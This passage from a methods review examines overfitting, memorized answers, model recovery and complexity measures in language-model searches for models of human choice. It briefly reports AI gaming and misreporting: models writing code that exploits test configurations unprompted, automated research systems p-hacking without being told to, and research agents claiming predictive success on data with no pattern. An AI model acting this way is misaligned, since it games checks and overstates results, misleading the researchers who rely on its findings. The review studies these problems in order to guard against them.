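For example, suppose the test set has 2,500 choices, and the difference in log-likelihood between a candidate and the hand-written model varies from choice to choice with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The standard error of the total difference is then 0.2 × √2,500 = 10 nats. The best of 1,000 candidates will lead by about 32 nats by chance. That lowers −2 times the log-likelihood, the misfit part of BIC, by 65 points and raises a normalized likelihood of 0.600 to 0.608. A lead of more than three standard errors would look decisive if a researcher had picked the model in advance, but its expected lead on new choices is zero.

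Many candidates in a real search are small edits of the same parent, so they are not independent. If the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which candidate scores highest. The expected lead is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the 32-nat lead falls to 16 nats.

Candidates also differ in true quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate how much in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Let s be the spread of true quality among the candidates, and let e be the standard error of the part of the measurement that the candidates don't share. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is √(s² + e²) times the same integral, and a fraction e²/(s² + e²) of that lead is luck. If s and e are both 10 nats, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates appears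 46 nats better than average but is actually 23 nats better.

Hu and Tang tested how much a search can inflate its own score, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final version's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably improve the final result.

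The same problem can arise in research on behavior. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) applied GeCCo to data from 72 people who each made 19 risky choices while describing their reasoning aloud. The study ran the search ten times per person on the same split, scored candidates on 10 held-out choices, and reported the best model of the ten runs. It therefore used the same 10 choices to select the model and to evaluate it. This affects the study's main comparison, between searches with and without the spoken reports, less than the scores themselves because both sides took the best of ten. The comparison can still be biased, because if the reports make the candidates more varied, the best of them will look better even when the average candidate is no better.

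### Test data used more than once

One remedy is to choose the final model on data that the search did not use. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) measured the benefit in a search for programs that solve logic problems faster. Choosing the final program on separate validation problems, instead of keeping the one that did best on the training problems, improved speed on a third set of test problems for every search strategy it tested.

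The chosen program's validation score is still inflated, because the program was chosen for that score. If validation scores also guide the search, as they do in DisCo and GeCCo, the validation data gradually become training data.

Econometricians met this problem long before language models. Halbert White's reality check (2000) tests whether the best of many models beats a benchmark by more than luck would allow. Adapted to data from many people, it works like this:

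1. Compute every candidate's average lead over the benchmark.
2. Draw a new sample of people from the original one, with replacement, and recompute all the leads.
3. Subtract each candidate's original lead from its new one, so that no candidate has a real advantage, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the winner's original lead.

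The scores of near-identical candidates rise and fall together in every sample, so the test automatically allows for correlation between candidates. But it requires a score for every candidate on every person, so researchers have to keep the rejected candidates too. It also assumes that the list of candidates was fixed in advance. An evolutionary search generates new candidates based on earlier scores, and if those scores came from the same data, the correction is too weak.

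Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout (2015) for that situation. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. For each candidate, a program compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added. The held-out data therefore becomes less reliable as a test mainly when candidates overfit. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) proposed a related rule for competitions, under which a leaderboard publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin.

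*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier language models, when used to search for programs, write code that exploits the particular configurations in the test, even when nothing in the prompt encourages it. This can make the test set less useful for checking whether the fit is real.

The simplest safeguard is a final dataset that researchers open once, after they have finalized the model and the analysis. It has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

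Public datasets are hard to reserve for a final test. Rmus and colleagues searched for models of product choice using data that Hilbig and Moshagen published in 2014, and Jagadish and colleagues later tested the rule found by their system, AutoCog, on data from the same study. AutoCog's search didn't use those data, but a similar rule had already done well on them, so the result was less surprising than one from new participants would have been.

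*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) points out that a flexible family of rules that could have fit almost anything can pass even a perfect final test as easily as a theory that made a precise prediction. The test gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but only for the rule that was selected from the family to fit the data.

### Answers the language model already knew

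Language models are trained on much of the psychological literature, so a rule that appears to come from the data may come from memory. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) measured recall by giving 14 language models a brief description of each of 118 scientific problems, with no data, and asking for the published formula. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and 46 formulas were recalled by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1 percent.

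The study also altered some problems so that the hidden law contained structure missing from the published one. In an altered version of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all 14 models found the textbook form and none found the full law. Across the altered problems, having learned the formula helped models find the published part but not the full law. They found the published part 92 percent of the time when every model had learned the formula and 61 percent when none had, but they found the full law only 12 to 13 percent of the time in either case.

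Other researchers have tried to make recall harder. *LLM-ACES* (2026) found that a language model exactly reproduced 31 of 120 well-known physics equations and took this as a sign of recall. The study replaced variable names with neutral labels such as x₀ and x₁. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) rewrites familiar equations in unfamiliar forms and adds synthetic problems whose answers are not in any textbook.

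For models of behavior, the damage depends on the form of the model. A large network might have memorized the participants' choices, which would inflate its score. A program with three parameters can't store thousands of choices, so it predicts as well as its score indicates even if the language model reproduced it from its training data. But the test may no longer be independent. On the planning task, the best program of Rmus and colleagues used separate learning rates for common and rare transitions, much like a candidate model in the 2020 paper by Feher da Silva and Hare that supplied the data. If that paper was in the language model's training data, holding out some participants would not make the test independent, because earlier researchers had already tried a similar formula on the dataset.

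Rmus and colleagues checked for contamination with LogProber, a method that estimates whether a language model has memorized a given text. Their prompts scored between 0.02 and 0.65, below the threshold of 1. This is evidence that the model hadn't memorized the prompts, but it does little to rule out that the model had learned the relevant theories from other texts.

Jagadish and colleagues instead note that AutoCog's language model has a training cutoff of January 2025, and that similar programs from earlier searches became public well after that. But the paper by Rmus and colleagues first appeared in February 2025, only the month after the cutoff. The central idea is also older than either system. In 2018, Parpart, Jones and Love showed that varying the strength of a learner's prior assumptions gives a continuum of strategies, from ordinary linear regression to the heuristics take-the-best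 and tallying, which both appear when the prior is infinitely strong. Rmus and colleagues compare their program's discount parameter to the strength of that prior. Two language models may therefore find similar rules because both were trained on the same paper.

Researchers can ask the language model for its best guess before it sees any data, and count only the improvement over that guess. They can also hide the task's name and story from the model. A stronger test uses simulated people who follow a rule that nobody has published.

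### Recovering a known rule

In a model recovery test, researchers simulate choices from a known rule and check whether their procedure finds that rule. The simulated data should have as many people and trials and as much noise as the real data, and they have to go through the entire search, not only the final step of fitting parameters.

Rmus and colleagues ran such a test on two tasks. With simulated product choices, GeCCo recovered the main features of take-the-best and tallying. With simulated reward learning, it recovered a Rescorla–Wagner model with two learning rates. They then simulated learners with stickiness, a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward. GeCCo returned a model in which values decay. They count this model as a close match.

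That last result is a partial failure for anyone who wants an explanation, because stickiness is a habit of responding, while decay suggests that people forget. The two mechanisms behave alike because decay lowers the value of the option the person didn't pick. If options A and B are both worth 0.5 and the person picks A, a decay of 10 percent lowers B to 0.45. A is now ahead, just as if it had received a bonus for being the last choice.

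This matters because searches on real data keep finding decay. The value of the unchosen option decays in GeCCo's best model of human reward learning, and also in the model DisCo found when it started from a standard learning model. Both groups suggest that this may reflect forgetting or memory limits. A search that turns simulated stickiness into decay can't support that interpretation by itself. Kwon and colleagues offer a way to distinguish decay from stickiness. Their model predicts that the longer people leave an option unchosen, the longer they will take to return to it. A bonus for the most recent choice alone would not produce that pattern.

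In a harder version of the test, AutoCog recovered some deliberately odd strategies, such as always alternating, but its accuracy fell as Jagadish and colleagues added noise.

Whether a search recovers a rule also depends on the experiment. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of reward learner and graded the discovered networks on how well they predicted choices in new experiments, whether the same internal variables influenced one another as in the true learner, and whether those variables changed over time in the same way. Their system designs each new experiment so that the predictions of its current candidate models differ as much as possible. It needed 5 to 10 times fewer experiments to reach a given level of recovery than when rewards were random. If a recovery test fails, better experiments may therefore help more than a better search.

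### When noise hides the rule

Some failures cannot be fixed with the available data. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated observations from known equations, added normally distributed noise, and examined when the true equation stopped being the most plausible one. They measured plausibility by description length, which combines a model's misfit with a penalty for complexity.

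The limit follows from comparing the true equation with a rival that predicts the same constant every time. The true equation fits better but costs more to state. It has the shorter description only if

(N/2) × ln(1 + δ²/s²) > Δ + ((k − 1)/2) × ln N

Here N is the number of observations, δ² is the variance of the true equation's output, s² is the variance of the noise, k is the number of parameters, and Δ is the extra penalty for the equation's form. The left side is the improvement in fit, and the right side is the penalty for the equation's complexity.

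Suppose there are 100 observations, and the true equation has three parameters and a form that takes 10 nats to describe. The equation then adds 14.6 nats to the description length, and it gives a shorter total description than a constant only while the standard deviation of the noise is less than 1.7 times that of the signal. With 400 observations, the limit rises to 3.5 times. Above the limit, no method can identify the true equation from the data alone, though outside knowledge could still favor it.

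The formula gives an upper limit, because some third equation may beat the true one at a lower noise level. In one set of simulations with 100 observations, the true equation began to lose in some datasets at a noise level of about 0.6 and lost in nearly all datasets above 2.

Accurate prediction is not evidence that the search has found the true equation. Well beyond the limit, the selected models still predicted about as accurately as the noise allowed, because almost any model does when noise accounts for most of the error.

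Choices are yes-or-no events, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but the same reasoning does. Suppose the true rule predicts that people choose B 60 percent of the time where a simpler rule predicts 55 percent. Each choice then favors the true rule by only 0.005 nats on average. If the true rule has two more parameters and takes 10 more nats to state, it becomes the better description only after about 3,600 choices.

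Careless data processing can lower the limit further. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) studied equations for how quantities change over time. Even a little noise made the true equation impossible to recover when the search used rates of change estimated from the measurements, but fitting the measured quantities directly brought the search close to the theoretical limit.

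### Data with nothing to find

Researchers can also run the whole search on data that contain no pattern, such as random choices by simulated people. On such data, AutoCog ended up with theories equivalent to guessing. Researchers can use the winning scores from many of these runs to estimate how large a lead the search can produce by luck.

Automated research agents often fail this kind of test. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent could try different forecasting models and then had to state whether its forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 samples, none of the predictors were related to returns, but the agents still predicted that they would beat the average in 16 to 44 percent of those samples. A standard regression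 test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave a false positive in 8 percent.

Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level after accounting for every model they had tried. False positives fell to between 0 and 3 percent, but the agents also missed more real patterns. When one predictor had a weak effect, detection fell from 74 to 45 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 59 to 6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had detected more without the rule mostly because they accepted weaker evidence, since none of the three showed a clear advantage over a regression test that allowed the same number of false positives.

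Simulated data can also have leaks. In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu built the returns by resampling from a limited pool of real values. Some of the agents' models matched repeated sequences and used them to forecast the next return. Testing a search on reshuffled real choices could allow the same shortcut, which is worth checking for.

One sentence about earlier research changed the agents' conclusions. When Liu told Claude Opus 5.5 that previous studies pointed to a real signal, it reported success in 61 percent of samples. When Liu told it instead that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, it reported success in 32 percent of the same samples. A prompt that describes the expected finding can therefore affect the result of a search.

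*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites two studies in which automated research systems often p-hacked (tried analyses until one gave a significant result) without being told to. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) shows that agents can easily draw conflicting but plausible hypotheses from one dataset, and argues that they should instead be used to look for evidence against a hypothesis.

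The usual defense is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they have the data. It works poorly for studies of language models, because a researcher can run the model privately as often as they like before registering anything. Studies of human behavior don't have that problem as long as they recruit new participants, because nobody can see those participants' choices in advance.

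## Measuring how simple the rule is and how much behavior it rules out

Even accurate predictions of new choices reveal little about people if the model could have fit almost any behavior. The usual safeguard is to penalize each adjustable parameter, by 2 points in AIC and ln n points in BIC, where n is the number of observations. Both give models with the same number of parameters the same penalty, though such models often differ greatly in flexibility.

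### Why counting parameters fails

One parameter is enough to fit any sequence of choices. A model with a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, can predict that the choice on trial t is B if the t-th binary digit of θ is 1 and A if it is 0. For someone who chooses B, A, B, B, the digits are 1011, so θ = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875, and the model gets all four choices right. For 200 choices, θ needs 200 binary digits, or about 60 decimal digits, because it is a copy of the data.

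Steven Piantadosi, in *One Parameter Is Always Enough* (2018), did the same for points on a graph with a smooth formula:

y = sin²(2^(τx) × arcsin √θ)

Laurent Boué (2019) used one-parameter formulas to reproduce images and sound. Doubling an angle shifts its binary digits by one place, so each value of x corresponds to a different stretch of digits. The constant τ sets the precision. AIC adds a 2-point penalty for the single parameter, the same as it would for a learning rate.

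Computers normally store a number with 53 binary digits, so a search could hide only about 50 choices in each parameter this way. Milder versions of the problem affect real comparisons. On the product task, the one-parameter program that Rmus and colleagues discovered beat a four-parameter hand-written model by 12.6 BIC points. If each person made 96 choices, the three extra parameters would add a penalty of 3 × ln 96 = 13.7 points, more than the gap. The hand-written model would then fit slightly better before the penalty, and the program's lead would depend on whether those three parameters add as much flexibility as BIC assumes.

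Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compares two two-parameter theories of risky choice. Expected utility assumes that people use the true probabilities but don't value money in proportion to its amount. In Cueva's version, an amount x is worth (ω + x)^α. Dual theory assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities, so that a probability p counts as exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ). Cueva simulated people stating their certainty equivalent for each of 50 lotteries, meaning the sure amount they find exactly as good as the lottery. Cueva generated 10,000 noisy datasets from each theory and counted how often each method picked the theory that had generated the data.

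| True theory | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation | Description length | Complexity (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% | 1.88 |
| Dual theory | >99% | >99% | >99% | 99% | 5.12 |

In expected utility, α and ω both change how sharply the value of money levels off, so their effects largely overlap. In dual theory, γ changes the shape of the probability distortion and δ changes its height, so together they can produce many more patterns of choice. Dual theory therefore often fits noisy data generated by expected utility better than expected utility does. Under AIC and BIC, both theories get the same penalty because they have the same number of parameters, so the better-fitting theory gets the better score.

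Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to four fifths of the data and scores it on the rest, fails for another reason. Because α and ω have overlapping effects, the data constrain them only weakly, and their estimates change a lot from one training set to the next. This makes the true theory predict poorly, and the false one often does better. Held-out accuracy still fairly measures how well a fitted model predicts, but here it is a poor guide to which theory is true.

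### Description length

If a model assigns probability P to a dataset, we can use it to encode the data in −ln P nats. A choice the model predicted with probability 0.8 takes 0.22 nats, and one it predicted with probability 0.2 takes 1.61 nats. Better predictions give a shorter description, and the minimum description length principle is to prefer the model that gives the shortest one.

The probability has to come from somewhere, though, and the best-fitting parameter values are known only after seeing the data. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) accounts for this by dividing the best-fit probability of the actual data by the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all the datasets the experiment could have produced. The description length is then

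description length = −ln P(data; best θ for the data) + COMP

COMP = ln Σ P(y; best θ for y)

where the sum runs over every possible dataset y. COMP, the complexity term, is large when the model can fit many different datasets well. It doesn't depend on the data that people actually produced.

Two binary choices give only four possible datasets, so we can do the sum by hand. The table gives the highest probability that each model can assign to each dataset.

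| Choices | Fair coin | Coin with free bias | Model that fits anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| COMP (nats) | 0 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

If a person chooses A twice, the coin with a free bias fits perfectly, and the description takes 0 + 0.92 = 0.92 nats. This is shorter than the fair coin's description, which takes ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If the person chooses A and then B, the best bias is one half, and the free-bias description takes 1.39 + 0.92 = 2.31 nats, which is longer than the fair coin's 1.39. The model that fits anything always takes 1.39 nats, exactly as many as listing the two choices without a model.

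The difference between the models grows with the amount of data. With ten choices, COMP is 1.54 for the coin with a free bias and 6.93 for the model that fits anything. The one-parameter digit formula can give any sequence a probability of 1, so for 200 choices its complexity is 200 × ln 2 = 139 nats. On the same scale, AIC's penalty is 1 nat and BIC's is 2.6.

For realistic experiments the sum has far too many terms, and Cueva uses an approximation that Jorma Rissanen derived in 1996:

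COMP ≈ (k/2) × ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

Here k is the number of parameters, and I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how much the predicted behavior changes when the parameters change slightly. The term with k is BIC's penalty, apart from a constant. The integral measures how much the model's behavior can vary over the whole range of its parameters, which a parameter count misses. For the coin, the integral equals π, so the approximation gives 1.38 nats for ten choices, compared with the exact 1.54. The integral does not grow with n, so BIC usually picks the same model in very large samples. The approximation assumes that the model is well behaved, which the digit formula is not.

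The same rule can be complex in one experiment and simple in another. Cueva compared one-parameter versions of expected utility and dual theory in three designs of 50 lotteries each. With widely spread prizes and probabilities, their complexities were 2.50 and 2.18. When the prizes were close together, the complexity of expected utility dropped to 0.19, because changing the value of money hardly changed the predictions. When all the probabilities were between 0.32 and 0.42, the complexity of dual theory dropped to 0.04. When the less complex theory had generated the data in these two narrow designs, cross-validation picked it in only 56 and 49 percent of the datasets, while AIC and BIC picked it in 88 percent. Description length picked the theory that had generated the data at least 94 percent of the time in all three designs.

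Because COMP doesn't depend on the responses, researchers can calculate it before recruiting anyone. If two candidate models differ greatly in complexity on the planned questions, AIC, BIC and cross-validation will tend to favor the more complex one, and a different set of questions may remove the imbalance.

The choice of method also changes conclusions about real people. Cueva reanalyzed certainty equivalents from 179 people in a 2010 study by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper. Description length assigned 86 people to a model with a single parameter for distorting probabilities, and 15 to the full four-parameter version of prospect theory. AIC and cross-validation chose the four-parameter version most often, AIC for 76 people and cross-validation for 78. Nobody knows these people's true rules, so only the simulations can show which method to trust.

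Description length can also lead to the wrong choice of model. Cueva simulated people who value delayed payments according to one of two discounting formulas. Both have two parameters, but the constant-sensitivity formula can produce anything from growing patience to growing impatience, while the hyperbolic one allows only growing patience. When the hyperbolic formula was true, description length identified it more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for AIC and BIC. When the constant-sensitivity formula was true, description length identified it 90 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent for AIC and BIC. On real answers from 67 people, description length favored the hyperbolic formula by only 0.64 nats, which is too little to decide between the two.

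The result can also depend on the analyst's choices. For numerical answers, such as certainty equivalents, complexity becomes infinite if the model's noise can shrink to zero, so the analyst has to set a minimum noise level. For the 179 people, Cueva derived this minimum from the answer scale, which had only 20 steps between a lottery's two prizes. The range allowed for each parameter also affects the result.

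COMP measures the flexibility within one formula, but not the freedom to choose the formula. If a search tries 100,000 programs and treats them all as equally plausible in advance, identifying the one it picked takes another ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats. A fair comparison with a hand-written model named in advance should include these extra nats. Alternatively, shorter programs could be given shorter codes, so that the penalty for a formula depends on its length.

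### The length of a program

Searches over programs need a complexity score that is cheap enough to compute thousands of times. DataDIVER, the system of Kasenberg and colleagues, uses measures that Maurice Halstead proposed for software in the 1970s. They depend on the number of operators in the code, such as + and =, and the number of operands, such as variables and constants:

volume = (total operators + total operands) × log₂(distinct operators + distinct operands)

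difficulty = (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands)

effort = volume × difficulty

Volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program symbol by symbol. Effort is meant to estimate how hard the program is for a programmer to understand, though whether people really can understand a rule is a separate question that takes tests with people. Here are the scores for three ways of writing the Rescorla–Wagner update, not counting parentheses and commas:

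| Code | Operators (distinct) | Operands (distinct) | Volume | Difficulty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = Q + a × (r − Q) | 4 (4) | 5 (3) | 25.3 | 3.33 | 84 |
| Q = (1 − a) × Q + a × r | 5 (4) | 6 (4) | 33.0 | 3.00 | 99 |
| Q = update(Q, a, r) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) | 13.9 | 1.33 | 19 |

DataDIVER searches in two stages. The first optimizes only for fit, and its best programs had, on average, 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the hand-written models. The second starts from the first-stage programs with the best trade-offs between fit and effort and uses a language model to simplify them, discarding any program whose fit falls below a floor. Kasenberg and colleagues ran it with three floors, which required programs to keep at least 50, 75 or 90 percent of the best program's improvement over the hand-written model.

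With the 90 percent floor, the simplest programs had 30 percent of the effort of the first-stage winners, and with the 50 percent floor they had about 10 percent. The programs from the lowest floor were simpler than the hand-written models, averaging 59 percent of their effort. Of the 58 programs from both stages, 54 fit significantly better than the hand-written model for their task. Most of the first-stage winners' complexity was therefore unnecessary for beating the hand-written models.

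With floors, researchers don't have to convert effort into nats, which would be arbitrary. They also get several models that balance fit and simplicity differently, instead of one winner. Castro and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an earlier search. In *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), a thread about that work, they describe an "efficient frontier" between accuracy and interpretability but say they chose their final programs mostly for accuracy. FunSearch, the search tool they adapted, already favors short programs to some extent, according to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

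One objection is that the length of a program depends on the language. The three lines of code in the table make identical predictions, but their effort scores range from 19 to 99. The third is short only because it assumes a language with a built-in command for the update. Psychologists used to a different set of standard operations would find different rules simple.

The classic reply comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another with a translator. The shortest programs that produce a given dataset in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of a translator, however large the dataset is, so the choice of language stops mattering with enough data.

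Behavioral data are rarely that plentiful. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* notes that the sequences in behavioral research often have only a few tens of values, which makes this kind of complexity hard to estimate. A translator between two programming languages can run to thousands of lines, while the models being compared may differ by a dozen symbols. The theorem also concerns the shortest possible program, which no general method can find, whereas Halstead's measures apply to whatever version the search produced.

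Researchers can fix the language and its built-in commands before the search, then rescore the final candidates in a second language. If the ranking changes, the difference in simplicity isn't worth reporting. The choice of language doesn't affect NML for a given rule, because NML depends only on the probabilities that the rule can produce. All three versions of the update therefore get the same COMP.

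Program length also does not measure flexibility hidden in the parameters. The digit formula is one line long, so its Halstead scores are excellent. A search that rewards short programs also needs to check what data those programs can fit.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success for theories that allow some outcomes and forbid the rest. It is the hit rate (the share of observations that the theory allows) minus the area (the share of possible outcomes that it allows). A theory that allows everything has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores 0.

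Cueva applied the measure to an experiment in which 96 people each chose one of eight strategies in a game about cooperation. Under one theory, people give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. This theory allows three of the eight strategies, and 53 people chose one of those, so its score is 53/96 − 3/8 = 0.18, the highest of the five theories. But a description of the data based on this theory took 2.22 nats per person, while naming one of eight strategies takes ln 8 = 2.08. The theory compressed the data only after Cueva added a softmax rule, which made some violations more likely than others.

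Selten's measure counts all misses equally, and it doesn't work for most discovered models. As Einsiedler points out, the exact predictions of a formula with a few parameters fill none of the space of possible behavior, just as a curve has no area. Every such formula would therefore get the same, perfect score for ruling out behavior.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure instead how close the formula can come to invented behavior. They use two numbers:

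completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

restrictiveness = average over invented behavior of (distance from the model's best fit / distance from the baseline)

The baseline is a simple rule such as guessing. Completeness is 1 if the model predicts as well as any model could, and 0 if it does no better than the baseline. Restrictiveness is 0 if the model can fit all the invented behavior perfectly, and 1 if it never fits that behavior better than the baseline does. Later versions divide the model's average error by the baseline's average error, instead of averaging the ratios of the two errors.

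Suppose 80 percent of people choose B in one product problem and 60 percent choose it in another. The baseline predicts 50 percent in both, so its squared distance from the real behavior is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. Invented behavior consists of random pairs of percentages, with every pair equally likely.

| Rule | Best fit | Squared distance | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in both problems | 50%, 50% | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
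| Same percentage in both problems | 70%, 70% | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Any percentage in the first, guess in the second | 80%, 50% | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Any percentage in each | 80%, 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule that predicts the same percentage in both problems fits some invented behavior well and some badly. If the invented behavior is 90 and 70 percent, the rule's best fit is 80 percent, and its squared distance is 0.02, against 0.20 for the baseline, a ratio of 0.1. If the invented behavior is 90 and 10 percent, the rule fits no better than the baseline, so the ratio is 1. The ratio averages 0.5 over all pairs. The rule that guesses only in the second problem rules out just as much behavior and fits the real behavior better, so it is the better of the two. The rule that allows any percentage in each problem fits perfectly, but that is no evidence for it, because it would have fit any behavior.

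### What prospect theory's good fit is worth

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to average certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries over gains. Prospect theory, with one parameter for the value of money and two for the distortion of probabilities, was 95 percent complete. To measure restrictiveness, they drew 100 invented sets of answers. Each answer had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and better lotteries had to get higher answers. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.29, or 0.28 in the version published in 2026.

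Even on invented answers, the theory achieved on average about 71 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline, which was the lottery's expected value. Its 95 percent on real answers is therefore much less impressive than it looks alone. The theory would have achieved most of that fit whatever people had answered, as long as they preferred better lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the theory contains some structure beyond that preference, but not very much.

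Simpler versions of the theory show which parameters are worth their flexibility:

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money, both for probability | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Both for probability | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value of money, one for probability | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Dropping the parameter for the value of money lowers completeness by only 4 points and raises restrictiveness by 0.20. The two versions with two parameters again show that counting parameters doesn't measure how much a model rules out, since the one that fits better also rules out more. But completeness and restrictiveness can't rank every pair of versions. Expected utility rules out far more behavior than the other versions but predicts behavior far less well, so the researcher has to decide how much each measure matters.

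Both numbers depend on what one compares the model with. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution of invented answers, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was 0.35 when they no longer required better lotteries to get higher answers, and 0.50 for lotteries with three prizes. They consider their conclusion robust because the theory looked flexible in every case. Still, a difference of 0.1 between separate studies means little unless both used the same invented data.

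The baseline matters at least as much. Expected utility is 18 percent complete when the baseline is expected value. Einsiedler used answers to the same kind of lotteries from the 2010 study, but took the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline and found that expected utility was 62 percent complete. Most of that comes from expected value, which has no parameters and is 49 percent complete against the same baseline.

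### Expected parameter values as part of the theory

Completeness and restrictiveness both let the model use whichever parameter values fit best. Einsiedler argues that this leaves out part of what a theory claims. Someone who knows the research on prospect theory would expect parameter values that imply people overweight small probabilities. Einsiedler therefore defines a theory as a formula together with any general restrictions, such as that people prefer better lotteries, and a distribution describing how plausible different parameter values are.

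Scoring such a theory means drawing parameter values from the distribution, predicting people's answers without fitting, and averaging the error over many draws. Einsiedler took the distribution for prospect theory and expected utility from a meta-analysis of 166 papers. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to results that disappoint them, has fewer published estimates, and its distribution comes from three studies.

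| Theory | Completeness when fitted | With values from the literature | Share kept | With any allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% | −0.50 |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% | −0.21 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% | −0.83 |

Disappointment aversion and expected utility look equally good when fitted. Without fitting, expected utility keeps most of its accuracy, while disappointment aversion does no better than always answering with the midpoint. The 3 percent is imprecise, but one standard error more would only raise it to about 25 percent, still far below the others. The last column shows that none of the three formulas predicts anything useful if its parameters are equally likely to take any value in their usual range.

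The parameter values from the literature also change how much the theories rule out. On Einsiedler's scale, where 0 means that a theory can match any behavior and 1 is the maximum, the formula of prospect theory scores 0.14 and that of expected utility 0.34. (Fudenberg and colleagues use a different scale, so 0.14 is not comparable with their 0.29.) With the parameter values included, prospect theory scores 0.96 and expected utility 0.88, so prospect theory both predicts better and rules out more. That ranking depends on how the formula and the parameter values are weighted, but expected utility would score higher only if the formula counted at least five times as much as the parameter values.

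The 66 percent also reflects how uncertain the distribution is. A wide distribution scores badly because many draws are inaccurate, even if their average is accurate. When prospect theory's parameters could take any allowed values, single draws did much worse than the midpoint, but the average of all draws was 81 percent complete. Einsiedler offers a second version of the measure for cases where the spread represents real differences between people. In that version, a theory scores higher for matching those differences.

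A newly discovered model has no earlier studies to supply its parameter values. Researchers who discover such a model can publish the distribution of values they found, so that the next study can draw from it without refitting. If a model predicts well only after it is refitted to every sample, much of its accuracy comes from the fitting. Whether it also works in different tasks and populations is a separate question of transfer.

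### Which measure to use

| Task | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a few finalists on the same data | Description length with NML | A probability for every response, and limits on the parameters |
| Guiding a search over thousands of programs | Halstead effort with a floor on fit | A language fixed in advance |
| Judging how impressive a good fit is | Completeness and restrictiveness together | A baseline, an estimate of the noise ceiling, and a rule for inventing behavior |
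| Testing a theory that only allows or forbids outcomes | Selten's predictive success, or description length | A list of all possible outcomes |
| Testing a theory with established parameter values | Einsiedler's version of completeness | Parameter estimates from other samples |

Description length has the advantage of combining fit and flexibility in one number. Completeness and restrictiveness are two separate numbers, which are easier to interpret and show whether a model does better because it predicts more or because it rules out more. Cueva shows that the two approaches are closely related. Replacing distances with likelihoods in the formula for restrictiveness gives a quantity whose logarithm equals COMP, up to a constant that is the same for every model.

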